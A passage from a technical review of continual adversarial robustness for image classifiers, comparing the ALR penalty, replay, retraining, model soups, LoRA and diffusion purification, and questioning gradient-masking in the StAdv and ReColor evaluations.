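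| ℓ∞ | +0.69 | +13.48 | +3.21 | not yet known | +6.72 |
| ReColor | −0.62 | +13.69 | +0.37 | +4.30 | +5.48 |

With replay, ALR hardly changed ℓ2 accuracy, and most of the improvement was on StAdv. After the last update, accuracy on the two ℓp attacks was nearly the same with and without ALR, so the 5.48-point gain in union accuracy depends on the StAdv and ReColor measurements.

Worst-attack replay without ALR reached a final union accuracy of 36.02%, slightly above the 34.92% of error-weighted replay with ALR. The penalty thus closed most of the accuracy gap between error-weighted replay, which needs less computation, and worst-attack replay, but not all of it.

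Dai and colleagues also tried penalizing changes in the network's last internal layer instead of its logits. After all three updates with replay, the best version had a union accuracy of 37.15%, about two points higher than with ordinary ALR, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 83.94%, nearly four points lower.

### Other attack pairs and datasets

These results combine the effect of ALR before deployment with its effect during updates. To separate the two effects, Dai and colleagues tested all 144 pairings of twelve initial attacks and twelve new ones on ImageNette. When both attacks were of the same type, the new one was stronger. Each update used error-weighted replay.

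One set of runs used the penalty only during initial training and then fine-tuned without it. ALR improved union accuracy for most pairs. The noise penalties often helped too, though less consistently.

In the other set, they started from ordinary classifiers and applied the penalty only during fine-tuning. ALR again improved union accuracy for most pairs, by as much as 8.66 points for a classifier that went from StAdv to Kaleidoscope (an attack that lays colored shapes over the picture). Uniform noise lowered it for many pairs. Noise also reduced accuracy on the training attack when used before deployment, and this side effect does more damage during an update with replay because both attacks are then training attacks. A defender could reasonably use noise to save time in initial training and then switch to ALR for the updates.

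ALR during fine-tuning had no consistent effect on accuracy against the initial attack, which rose for some pairs of attacks and fell for others. This accuracy generally fell when the new attack was ℓ∞. The gains in union accuracy came largely from better accuracy on the new attack, and accuracy on unaltered images clearly fell. These results weaken the case for using ALR to preserve old robustness in classifiers initially trained without it, such as ordinary robust classifiers that are already deployed.

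The full four-attack sequences show how much the benefit varies between datasets. The table gives the change in union accuracy on the known attacks when ALR is added to error-weighted replay, with ten epochs per update:

| Dataset | Initial attack | After first update | After second | After third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | +7.70 | +6.72 | +5.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | +4.78 | +3.77 | +1.01 |
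| ImageNette | ℓ2 | +2.58 | +3.80 | +6.31 |
| ImageNette | ℓ∞ | +3.19 | +0.81 | +1.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | +2.60 | +2.13 | −2.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | +1.21 | +1.26 | +0.13 |

ALR also produces gains in every ImageNette comparison, though they are usually smaller than on CIFAR-10. Dai and colleagues conclude that ALR generally doesn't improve fine-tuning on CIFAR-100. Five of the six differences there are positive, but they are small, and without repeated runs we can't tell how much is due to chance. With 25 epochs per update, three of the six are negative. ALR also lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-100 images in all six cases, by up to six points.

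They suggest that CIFAR-100 is a hard dataset for robustness to several attacks. Even without ALR, classifiers trained on it labeled only 60% to 70% of unaltered images correctly, and no method got much above 30% on StAdv. A network that has trouble separating a hundred classes may also have trouble satisfying a further constraint on its outputs. If so, the penalty could also work poorly on larger problems, such as the full ImageNet with its thousand classes, which these experiments did not test.

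### Are the StAdv and ReColor gains real?

Penalties on logits have misled researchers before. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) trained networks to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial version, and reported raising ImageNet accuracy under PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) then reduced the accuracy of a network trained this way to 0.6% with a targeted attack, the kind the defense was meant to withstand.

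In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) also examined two variants that need less computation. One pairs the logits of different unaltered images, and the other, logit squeezing, penalizes large logits directly. Both made it harder for gradient-based searches to find adversarial examples but provided no robustness. Adversarial logit pairing seemed to provide some, especially when combined with adversarial training, though much less than its inventors had claimed. Mosbach and colleagues also found that the result of a PGD test depends heavily on its settings.

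A gradient-based search can stall if training has made the loss nearly flat or very bumpy around each image. This problem, called gradient masking, also affected Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST classifier.

ALR has some of the same risk factors. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) argues that adversarial logit pairing acts partly as a penalty on the size of the logits, and a network can also reduce ALR by shrinking its logits. Because ALR's search takes a single step, a network could also lower the measured penalty by making that step uninformative, without reducing the largest possible change. Continual training may add to the problem. Mi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, report gradient masking when they add adversarial training to networks that learn in stages, though their stages introduce new classes instead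 of new attacks.

For ℓ2 and ℓ∞, there is good evidence against masking because the main experiments use the full AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack. Under AutoAttack, one classifier kept 62.22% ℓ2 accuracy after the StAdv update. An ImageNette classifier trained with ALR on ℓ2 attacks alone had 25.22% ℓ∞ accuracy, compared with 7.67% without ALR. This ImageNette result may be the best evidence in the paper that ALR provides real robustness to an attack outside the training set, although ℓ∞ attacks are fairly similar to ℓ2 attacks.

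The StAdv and ReColor figures depend on a 20-step gradient search with nothing to back it up. The paper's own tables suggest that the result changes a lot with the details of this search. Two classifiers trained with ALR appear both in the main experiments and in the ablations, or at least the figures match so closely that they are almost certainly the same networks. Their accuracies, in percent, were:

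| Classifier | Where reported | Unaltered images | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained on ℓ∞ | Main experiments | 83.18 | 58.15 | 51.49 | 34.78 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on ℓ∞ | Ablations | 83.18 | 58.21 | 51.47 | 19.50 |
| ImageNette, trained on ℓ2 | Main experiments | 89.76 | 84.41 | 25.22 | 28.23 |
| ImageNette, trained on ℓ2 | Ablations | 89.76 | 84.41 | 25.32 | 16.08 |

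The ImageNette classifier's ReColor accuracy is also 54.70% in the main experiments but 44.38% in the ablations. The paper describes only one procedure for these attacks, so some other setting, such as the step size, presumably changed. The StAdv test in the main experiments missed many adversarial examples that the one in the ablations found.

ALR still helps under the harder test, though not as much. On ImageNette, it raised StAdv accuracy by about 18 points in the main experiments (from 10.65% to 28.23%) and by about 11 points in the ablations (from 5.27% to 16.08%). The 48.23% on CIFAR-10 would probably be lower under the harder test too, but Dai and colleagues don't include a λ = 1 classifier in the ablations.

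Even the harder test may be too weak. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained only on Kaleidoscope attacks, without a penalty, scored 0% under StAdv and 0.80% under ReColor. Training with the ALR penalty at λ = 0.5 raised these scores to 27.92% and 63.33%, but the resulting classifier scored only 0.09% under ℓ2 attacks and 0% under ℓ∞ attacks. A classifier trained on ReColor itself did only slightly better under ReColor, at 67.48%, but scored 37.17% under ℓ2 attacks.

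The gains are large wherever the test is a short gradient search and absent where it is part of AutoAttack, as one would expect from gradient masking. This doesn't prove masking, because ReColor must change all pixels of one color in the same way, so a network could tolerate it and still fail when an attacker changes pixels independently. Training on colored shapes might even teach that tolerance, but it is harder to see why such training would help against StAdv.

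A few inexpensive checks would go a long way toward settling the matter:

- Run StAdv and ReColor with many more steps, several step sizes and repeated random starts, and see whether accuracy keeps falling.
- Create adversarial images against the classifier without ALR and show them to the one with ALR. If they fool it more often than a direct attack does, the direct attack is too weak.
- Use a gradient-free search over StAdv's arrows and ReColor's color grid.
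- Raise the attack strength until the changes overwhelm the picture. Accuracy should then fall to zero, and if it doesn't, the search is failing.

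## Is it better to update a classifier or to retrain it from scratch?

Retraining on all known attacks usually gives the more robust classifier, but it takes many times longer than updating. The accuracy gap depends heavily on which attack the deployed classifier was first trained on. Dai and colleagues compared updating with retraining on three datasets, with the same four attacks arriving in two orders: ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞, then ReColor; and ℓ∞, StAdv, ReColor, then ℓ2.

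### Accuracy once all four attacks are known

The retrained classifiers had 100 epochs on all four attacks, using either the worst attack for each image or one random attack per batch. The updated classifiers had 100 epochs on the first attack and ten more for each later one. Their final union accuracies, in percent, were:

| Dataset | First attack | Retrained, worst attack | Retrained, random attack | Updated, worst-attack replay | Updated, ALR and error-weighted replay |
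|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 37.44 | 30.76 | 36.02 | 34.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 37.44 | 30.76 | 41.48 | 38.24 |
| ImageNette | ℓ2 | 55.31 | 45.71 | 41.40 | 42.62 |
| ImageNette | ℓ∞ | 55.31 | 45.71 | 54.19 | 51.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 18.74 | 14.57 | 14.55 | 8.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 19.15 | 13.60 | 18.61 | 15.96 |

Retraining on the worst attack beat both kinds of updating in every case except CIFAR-10 starting from ℓ∞. Its lead over worst-attack replay ranged from half a point to almost 14 points. The largest gap was on ImageNette starting from ℓ2, and longer updates narrowed it only a little. With 25 epochs per update, the best updated classifier in that case reached 44.76%.

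The order in which attacks arrive doesn't affect a classifier trained from scratch, so the two CIFAR-100 rows seem to come from repeated runs of the same training. The differences between them give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. Union accuracy differed by 0.4 points between the two worst-attack runs and by one point between the two random-attack runs, whose StAdv accuracy differed by 3.5 points. Retraining's half-point lead on CIFAR-100 could therefore be due to chance, but its 14-point lead on ImageNette is surely real.

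The retrained classifiers also fall short of what their networks could achieve. A CIFAR-10 classifier retrained on ℓ2, StAdv and ℓ∞ had a union accuracy of 35.25% on those three attacks. One retrained on all four attacks had a union accuracy of 37.44% on all four, so the same network can reach at least that on the first three. The corresponding figures on ImageNette were 51.77% and 55.31%.

On CIFAR-10, the updated classifiers had better average accuracy. The one first trained against ℓ2 attacks and using ALR averaged 58.85%, compared with 54.50% for the best retrained classifier. It was more accurate than the classifier retrained on the worst attack by 10.5 points on ℓ2, 6 on StAdv and 7 on ReColor, but 5 points less accurate on ℓ∞. ℓ∞ was the hardest attack for both, so it largely determined their union accuracy. The ℓ2 accuracies were measured with AutoAttack, and the StAdv and ReColor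 accuracies with the weaker tests.

### The choice of first attack

Starting from ℓ∞ helped mostly on ℓ∞ itself, on the other two datasets as well as on CIFAR-10. With worst-attack replay, the final ℓ∞ accuracies in percent were:

| Dataset | Retrained on the worst attack | Updated, ℓ∞ first | Updated, ℓ2 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 41.69 | 44.21 | 37.77 |
| ImageNette | 56.94 | 55.08 | 41.83 |
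| CIFAR-100 | 22.20 and 22.39 | 22.14 | 17.25 |

Short updates taught the classifiers less ℓ∞ robustness than long initial training did, but they worked much better for StAdv. In the order that began with ℓ∞, the updated classifiers matched or beat the retrained ones on StAdv on all three datasets, even though they trained on StAdv only during updates. A defender who knows several attacks before deployment could therefore use the long initial training for the attack that is hardest to learn later. These experiments suggest that attack is ℓ∞, but they cover only two of the 24 possible orders, and in the order that didn't begin with ℓ∞, only two of the three updates included it.

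On ImageNette, the attack a classifier was first trained on mattered more than all the later updates combined. Before any update, a classifier trained only on ℓ∞ attacks had a union accuracy of 50.32% on the four attacks. No classifier that started from ℓ2 reached this accuracy after three updates, with or without ALR.

The attack strengths probably explain much of this. If the photographs are 224 pixels square, a common size for ImageNet networks, an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 can change an image by an ℓ2 distance of about 12, while the ℓ2 attack was limited to 1. The ℓ∞-trained classifier scored 78.39% under ℓ2 attack, but the ℓ2-trained one scored only 7.67% under ℓ∞ attack.

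In their ImageNet-UA tests, Kang and colleagues found ℓ2 the better training attack, but with a limit of about 9.4 on the scale used here. The strength of the first attack seems to matter at least as much as the choice between ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Kang and colleagues also found that training on several attacks jointly added little robustness to unforeseen ones.

Sometimes the best response to a new attack is to leave the classifier unchanged. In the CIFAR-10 sequences, the highest union accuracy on all four attacks was 44.03%, achieved by a classifier first trained against ℓ∞ with ALR and then updated once, for StAdv. The next two updates, for ReColor and ℓ2, lowered its union accuracy to 40.69% and then 38.24%. On ImageNette, the corresponding classifier scored 55.62% after the StAdv update, slightly above the retrained classifier's 55.31%, and fell to 51.95% after the other two updates.

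Some of the CIFAR-10 decline could come from the unreliable StAdv and ReColor tests, but ℓ∞ accuracy also fell from 46.39% to 42.19%, perhaps because each additional attack left fewer batches for ℓ∞. A defender should measure the deployed classifier's accuracy on a new attack before updating it, and compare the union accuracy of the old and new versions before replacing the old one.

Dai and colleagues leave open which first attack is best. They also suggest measuring how similar a new attack is to the known ones, to help decide whether an update will be enough or the classifier needs retraining.

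### Training time

The training times for CIFAR-10, in hours, show how much faster updates are. The totals assume that the defender trains on ℓ2 before deployment and then updates or retrains after each new attack:

| Method | StAdv arrives | ℓ∞ arrives | ReColor arrives | Total with initial training | Final union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update, error-weighted replay | 2.40 | 2.27 | 2.34 | 15.69 | 29.44% |
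| Update, ALR and error-weighted replay | 3.47 | 2.87 | 3.35 | 26.86 | 34.92% |
| Update, worst-attack replay | 4.00 | 5.62 | 8.45 | 26.75 | 36.02% |
| Retraining, random attack | 10.92 | 10.92 | 13.15 | 43.67 | 30.76% |
| Retraining, worst attack | 23.69 | 79.04 | 61.09 | 172.50 | 37.44% |

ALR and worst-attack replay took nearly the same total time, and worst-attack replay scored about a point higher at the end. ALR needs 17.17 hours of initial training instead of 8.68, but its updates stay at around three hours. Worst-attack replay's updates take longer with every attack added, and with ten known attacks, one update could take close to a day.

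In their conference slides, Dai and colleagues describe updating as "over 3x as fast for each time step" as training from scratch. That figure is consistent with a comparison to the fastest form of retraining, which uses random attacks. Compared with retraining on the worst attack, an ALR update was about seven times as fast for StAdv and 18 times as fast for ReColor.

If a defender knows all four attacks before deployment, training on them together takes less total time than updating the classifier for each one. One round of random-attack training on all four takes 13.15 hours, about half as long as the whole ALR sequence, and gives a union accuracy of 30.76%. The ALR sequence takes 14 hours longer and raises union accuracy by about four points. Once a classifier is in service, however, its initial training is already done, so the fair comparison is between 3.35 hours for the next update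 and 13.15 hours for a new classifier.

All these times are approximate. The 2025 preprint lists initial ALR training at 17.17 hours in its main results and 11.15 in its appendix, and retraining on the worst of four attacks at 61.09 hours in the main results and 55.54 in the appendix. The accuracies match exactly, so these are almost certainly the same networks. Every from-scratch training run reported in both places has a longer time in the main text, while the update times agree. Perhaps the longer times cover all 100 epochs and the shorter ones stop at the best epoch. With the shorter time for initial training, the ALR sequence would take about 21 hours, clearly less time than worst-attack replay.

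The way the paper counts training time also favors retraining. Dai and colleagues say they count all ten epochs for updates, but only the hours up to the best epoch for classifiers trained from scratch. A defender can't know which epoch is best without training past it. Some of the reported times are also odd. Retraining on three attacks reportedly took longer than retraining on four, and the appendix gives 75.49 hours for one ten-epoch CIFAR-100 update whose 25-epoch version took 8.34 hours. The advantage of updating is far too large for such errors to explain, but they make small differences in time unreliable.

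A defender can do both, deploying an update within hours while a new classifier trains in the background. This would be well worthwhile for an ImageNette classifier that started from ℓ2, since 14.60 hours of retraining gives about 14 points more union accuracy than worst-attack replay. For the CIFAR-10 classifier that started from ℓ∞, retraining would take about 60 hours and produce a classifier four points worse than the update.

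*Robustness Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* points out that a newer model with better overall robustness can fail on inputs that the old one handled. For example, if the old classifier withstands an attack on 60 of 100 images and the new one on 65, the new one may fail on eight of the original 60 and succeed on 13 others. Updating might cause fewer of these new failures than retraining because it starts from the old weights, but Dai and colleagues report only total accuracies, so their results don't show whether it does.

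### A worked test of continual adaptive robustness

Suppose a defender who aims for CAR tolerates a union error of 70% during a five-hour grace period and 50% at other times. The CIFAR-10 classifier that started from ℓ2 and used ALR with error-weighted replay would do as follows:

| Stage | Known attacks | Union error | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | ℓ2 | 30.16% | 50% | pass |
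| StAdv arrives | ℓ2, StAdv | 51.77% to 68.73% | 70% | pass |
| After the StAdv update | ℓ2, StAdv | 44.17% | 50% | pass |
| ℓ∞ arrives | ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞ | at least 84.64% | 70% | fail |
| After the ℓ∞ update | ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞ | 64.32% | 50% | fail |
| ReColor arrives | all four | 64.48% | 70% | pass |
| After the ReColor update | all four | 65.08% | 50% | fail |

The second row is a range because the paper doesn't report the initial classifier's union accuracy on ℓ2 and StAdv alone. That accuracy is at least 31.27%, the union accuracy on all four attacks, and at most 48.23%, the StAdv accuracy.

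The classifier failed when ℓ∞ arrived because the earlier StAdv update had reduced its ℓ∞ accuracy from 34.00% to 15.36%. During that update, the defender didn't yet know about ℓ∞ and so had no reason to replay that attack. The initial classifier would have met the 70% limit when ℓ∞ arrived if it had been left unchanged. Every update finished within five hours, so slow updates did not cause the failure.

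No CIFAR-10 classifier in the paper, updated or retrained, had a union error below 50% on ℓ2, StAdv and ℓ∞ attacks, so more time wouldn't have brought the error below that limit.

When the same method started from ℓ∞, the union error after an update never exceeded 61.76%, and the error when a new attack arrived never exceeded about 70%. This classifier would pass at every stage if the limits were 71% when a new attack arrives and 62% after an update. The classifier that started from ℓ2 would need limits of about 85% and 66%. These limits were chosen to fit the results, but a real defender would have to set them beforehand.

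The StAdv passes are also doubtful. Two other ALR classifiers lost a little over 40% of their accuracy on the harder StAdv test in the same paper. A similar loss would lower the initial classifier's StAdv accuracy from 48.23% to about 27%, and it would fail as soon as StAdv was introduced. The classifier that started from ℓ∞ scored 19.50% on the harder test, so its error would be at least 80.5%, well over a 71% limit.

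### Network size

A larger network might be able to become robust to more attacks, but the evidence is mixed. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* reports that larger models were more robust across attack strengths in earlier work, but calls scaling them up impractical because of the computation required. *GRAPE* (2026), which proposes adding capacity gradually during training, cites results in which more parameters did not increase robustness and a smaller final stage sometimes did. Width, depth and the distribution of channels between stages all matter, so the number of parameters alone is a poor predictor of robustness.

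*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) gives the most favorable figures for larger models. Across 36 vision models, a tenfold increase in model size lowered the attacks' success rate by 13.4% on average, compared with 3.2% for a tenfold increase in training data. But its tests include random noise, masks, common corruptions and changes of style, which are much weaker than attacks that search for the worst image. It also reports that adversarial fine-tuning of ResNet-50s improved results across structural changes but not across changes in color, so an update for one attack type may not cover others.

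None of these papers tests whether a larger classifier does better over a series of updates. The ImageNette results suggest that size wasn't the main obstacle on that dataset. The same small ResNet-18 reached 55.31% when retrained and 54.19% when updated from ℓ∞, but only 41.40% when updated from ℓ2. It had enough capacity for all four attacks, so the lower score came from how it was trained.

### ImageNet and large vision models

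Few experiments use the full ImageNet, mainly because training on it takes so much computation. One pass through its 1.28 million training images, at 224 by 224 pixels, covers about 1,250 times as many pixels as one pass through CIFAR-10. *Generalist++* (2025) notes that the computation required still limits adversarial training at this scale. Its ImageNet experiments use three attack steps per image instead of ten and an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 limit.

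*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) studies several large robust classifiers, including ConvNeXt-L, Swin-L and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. All were trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, the three named here for 300 epochs. Retraining one of them for every new attack would take a great deal of compute, so updating would save far more than on CIFAR-10. These models have also already been trained against ℓ∞, which was the better first attack in the experiments by Dai and colleagues, though those experiments allowed changes twice as large.

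The best evidence that short updates can work on ImageNet comes from Croce and Hein, who fine-tuned a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ2 attacks and two small vision transformers trained against ℓ∞ attacks. One epoch gave each model some robustness to a different ℓp attack. One transformer, XCiT-S, started with very little ℓ1 robustness and reached 33.9% accuracy under ℓ1 attack after that epoch. Croce and Hein report that the fine-tuned models were nearly as robust as models of the same architecture trained specifically for the new attack. In one CIFAR-10 case, fine-tuning an ℓ1-robust network against ℓ2 attacks gave better ℓ2 robustness than training against them from scratch.

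These are single updates from one ℓp attack to another, meant to make the classifier robust to the new attack, not to both. *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies training over several stages, but with only a few adversarial examples at each. On ImageNette, starting with ℓ∞ nearly closed the gap to retraining, while on CIFAR-100, ALR did little and union accuracy stayed below 20%. Updating large ImageNet classifiers on a sequence of attacks like the one used on CIFAR-10, with StAdv and ReColor and plenty of training images, would show which pattern they follow.

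## Can a classifier be adapted without retraining all its weights?

Fine-tuning a whole network can overwrite the weights that made it robust to earlier attacks. To avoid this, a defender can average the weights of several networks, train only a small part of the network, or clean each image before classifying it. Each approach works to some degree, but none of the experiments below updates an already robust classifier for an attack like StAdv or ReColor and then measures union accuracy on the old and new attacks.

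### Averaging the weights of robust networks

A model soup is a network whose weights are averages of the weights of other networks. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, made soups from networks robust to different ℓp attacks. On CIFAR-10, they trained a WideResNet-28-10 against one attack, such as ℓ∞, and then fine-tuned copies of it for ten epochs each against ℓ1 and ℓ2. If θ₁ stands for the weights of the original ℓ∞ network and θ₂ for those of the copy fine-tuned on ℓ1, a soup of the two is

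θ = w θ₁ + (1 − w) θ₂

Suppose w is 0.6, and one weight is 0.30 in the original and 0.50 in the copy. In the soup, it is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.38. Averaging every weight this way gives a single network that runs as fast as the original or the copy. As w falls from 1 to 0, the soup gradually loses ℓ∞ robustness and gains ℓ1 robustness, so the defender can choose a balance without further training.

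Averaging the weights of two networks only makes sense if each weight has roughly the same role in both. For example, two small networks could each have one unit for edges and one for colors, but in opposite order. They may classify equally well, but each unit in their average would respond half to edges and half to colors. Copies of one network probably keep their units in the same order through a short fine-tuning, but nothing makes the order match in networks trained from separate random starts.

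Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, mixed the weights of two ImageNet networks that they had trained separately, one robust and one ordinary. The robust network labeled 76.88% of unaltered images correctly and the ordinary one 82.64%, but an equal mix labeled only 0.14% correctly, about the same as guessing among a thousand classes. Mixing 10% of the ordinary network into the robust one cut its accuracy under attack from 56.19% to 8.56%.

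Croce and colleagues found that, when the networks shared a starting point, some soups for the ℓ1–ℓ2 and ℓ2–ℓ∞ pairs were more robust than the networks specialized for each attack. ℓ1 and ℓ∞ were harder to combine, and networks fine-tuned on both attacks together did better than the soups.

The paper plots accuracy on single attacks as curves but gives exact figures for union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under all of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. The best soup from the three networks reached 42.0%, compared with 47.2% for a network fine-tuned on all three attacks with the worst-attack objective. That soup used only the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ networks, which fits Croce and Hein's earlier finding that training on those two attacks also gives robustness to ℓ2.

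The soup saves only some of the work of retraining, because adding a new attack still means fine-tuning every weight of a copy. The defender must also know the attack well enough to train on it. Each copy was fine-tuned for ten epochs, the same as the jointly trained network, though joint training ran three attacks on each image instead of one. The main benefit is that the old network stays unchanged and the defender can adjust the balance later.

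Croce and colleagues suggest adding new ingredients as attacks appear, but all the ingredients they used were either ordinary networks or networks robust to ℓp attacks. A network fine-tuned on StAdv would be an obvious ingredient to try.

They also used soups to adapt to new kinds of images, such as sketches. They mixed four ImageNet networks, one ordinary and three robust, in several hundred ways and tested the mixes on labeled images from each new source. Some mixes gave a network a negative weight, which moves the soup away from that network. About 100 images were enough to choose a good mix.

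A defender facing a new attack couldn't do the same with 100 intercepted images, because those images were made to fool the old weights. A mix could score well on them and still be easy to fool, so the defender would have to rerun the attack on each mix.

### Training a small part of the network

An adapter is a small set of weights that a network uses for one kind of input while sharing its other weights across all inputs. Rebuffi and colleagues tested adapters in a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and represents each one as a list of 768 numbers. It also has one list that belongs to no patch, called the classification token. They gave the network two versions of this token, one for unaltered images and one for adversarial ones, and trained the whole network on both kinds of image. The second token adds 768 numbers to a network of 86 million weights. The results on ImageNet,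 with ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, were:

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|
| Two tokens, using the one for unaltered images | 83.56% | 0.01% |
| Two tokens, using the one for adversarial images | 77.69% | 49.87% |
| One token, trained on both kinds of image | 82.37% | 0% |
| One token, trained only on adversarial images | 76.88% | 56.19% |

Changing 768 numbers can switch a network between fragile and fairly robust behavior. But the other 86 million weights learned both behaviors during the same training, so this doesn't show that a defender could make a deployed classifier robust by training a new token. When Rebuffi and colleagues adapted the network to other datasets, training only the token and the final layer gave an average accuracy of at most 80.70% on unattacked images, compared with 88.40% for training all the weights.

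The defender also has to decide which token to use without knowing whether an image is adversarial. Averaging the two tokens avoids the decision but gives up some accuracy or robustness. The robustness tests cover only ℓ∞ attacks, so they do not measure union accuracy across attack types.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is better suited to updating a deployed classifier because it freezes all the existing weights. For a weight matrix W, it trains two thin matrices A and B, and the network then uses W + AB in place of W. If W is 768 by 768, it has 589,824 weights. At rank 16, A has 16 columns and B has 16 rows, so together they have 24,576 weights, about 4% as many. Removing AB restores the old classifier exactly, but AB may reduce robustness to old attacks while it is in use, which matters because attackers can still use them.

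In *Elytra*, Neddo, Atindama and colleagues (2025) train one LoRA module for each new attack on traffic-sign classifiers. At rank 16, adapting the layers they list in a transformer with 86 million weights would add at least 1.2 million weights, but their claim of 99.7% fewer trainable weights implies a smaller module. The attacks include FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, all with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and two that paste a square or round sticker onto the sign. They count these as five attacks, but the first three are different ways of searching for the same type of change.

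They combined the modules in two ways. One was to train all five separately and average them. The other was to train them in sequence, with each new module learning on top of the frozen earlier ones. The accuracies for one transformer, in percent, were:

| Classifier | Unaltered images | PGD | Square sticker | Round sticker | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.74 | 75.14 | 89.14 | 94.33 | 73.65 |
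| Round-sticker module only | 99.07 | 78.21 | 98.30 | 98.77 | 77.50 |
| Five modules, averaged | 59.30 | 53.09 | 52.31 | 54.41 | 53.97 |
| Five modules, in sequence | 99.42 | 98.82 | 98.70 | 99.18 | 98.37 |

The round-sticker module came first in the sequence, and accuracy on round stickers was still 99.18% after four more modules. Neddo and colleagues conclude that training in sequence avoids catastrophic forgetting. The averaged modules failed even though, like the models in a model soup, they all started from the same network. A shared starting point evidently doesn't guarantee that averaging will work.

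But the test used by Neddo and colleagues looks far too easy. The original network had no adversarial training, yet it scored 73.65% under AutoAttack. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) tested three ordinary transformers on CIFAR-10 at the same attack strength, and all three scored 0%. Neddo and colleagues train on adversarial images computed against the original network and seem to test on such images too, whereas a real attacker would target the updated network. Their results therefore show that a classifier can learn to label successive batches of adversarial images without forgetting the earlier ones, which is easier than withstanding new attacks.

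They don't report union accuracy. After the full sequence, the error rates on the five attacks add up to about 6%, so union accuracy on these test images must be at least 93%. It could be much lower under attacks on the updated network.

Wang and colleagues test their updates properly, with AutoAttack run against the finished network. Instead of adding a module, they train a small share of the existing weights. They run one epoch of adversarial training to find the weights with the largest gradients, select the top 5% in the main layers, and freeze the rest. The results for a transformer on CIFAR-10 were:

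| Weights trained | Number | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Time for 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85.2 million | 85.04% | 41.16% | 4.86 hours |
| LoRA module | 4.7 million | 79.51% | 38.63% | 7.08 hours |
| Selected weights | 3.1 million | 82.55% | 41.61% | 4.84 hours |

On the other two transformers, training only the selected weights gave accuracy under AutoAttack two to three points lower than training all the weights. LoRA did worse in every case.

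Training fewer weights saved some memory but no time, and LoRA took almost 50% longer than full training. Generating adversarial images still requires computing gradients through the whole network, however few weights are updated. A defender with a short grace period would therefore gain little from either method. Both are more useful when memory is scarce or when the defender wants to be able to undo an update.

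Wang and colleagues started from networks with no robustness, so their results don't show whether existing robustness survives adaptation. But they did find that setting the 5% most important weights to zero cut a network's accuracy under PGD from 43.60% to 3.70%, so its robustness depended heavily on a small share of its weights. If robustness to StAdv depends on the same weights, training them on StAdv could destroy the earlier robustness even if all the others stay frozen.

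They found that different attacks selected mostly the same weights, with overlaps of 83% to 92%. But those attacks all search for ℓ∞ changes, so the overlap may be much smaller for StAdv or ReColor.

Researchers have also applied LoRA to models that handle text or sound as well as images. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that training on a few examples made CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, more robust to FGSM and PGD attacks. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) adds LoRA only to a projection layer at the end of the network.

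### Cleaning the image first

A defender can also leave the classifier alone and try to remove the attacker's changes from each image. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) does this with a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. The defense, known as DiffPure, works as follows:

1. Add random noise to the incoming image, enough to drown out the attacker's small changes.
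2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise in many small steps.
3. Give the result to the classifier.

The diffusion model trains on ordinary images, without adversarial examples, so the defender doesn't need to know which attack is coming. In principle, a new attack requires no update. However, prediction takes more computation because every image has to go through the diffusion model first. The added noise can also make the classifier mislabel an image it would otherwise get right.

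Cleaning doesn't usually recover the original picture. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that it mostly weakens the attacker's changes by smoothing them.

The robustness of such a defense is hard to measure. The attacker needs gradients through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory, and the random noise changes the gradients on each run. A common shortcut is to compute the gradient as if the cleaning step left the image unchanged. This works fairly well against blurring or JPEG compression, which alter an image only slightly, but poorly against diffusion models. The attack then fails because its gradients are wrong, and the defense appears robust.

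In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack using approximate gradients on 100 images left accuracy at 69%, slightly higher than before the attack. The gradients were no more useful than random noise. A second attack succeeded by computing the gradient through all nine steps of the cleaning process, but it took two days on two A100 processors for only 64 images, all correctly classified beforehand.

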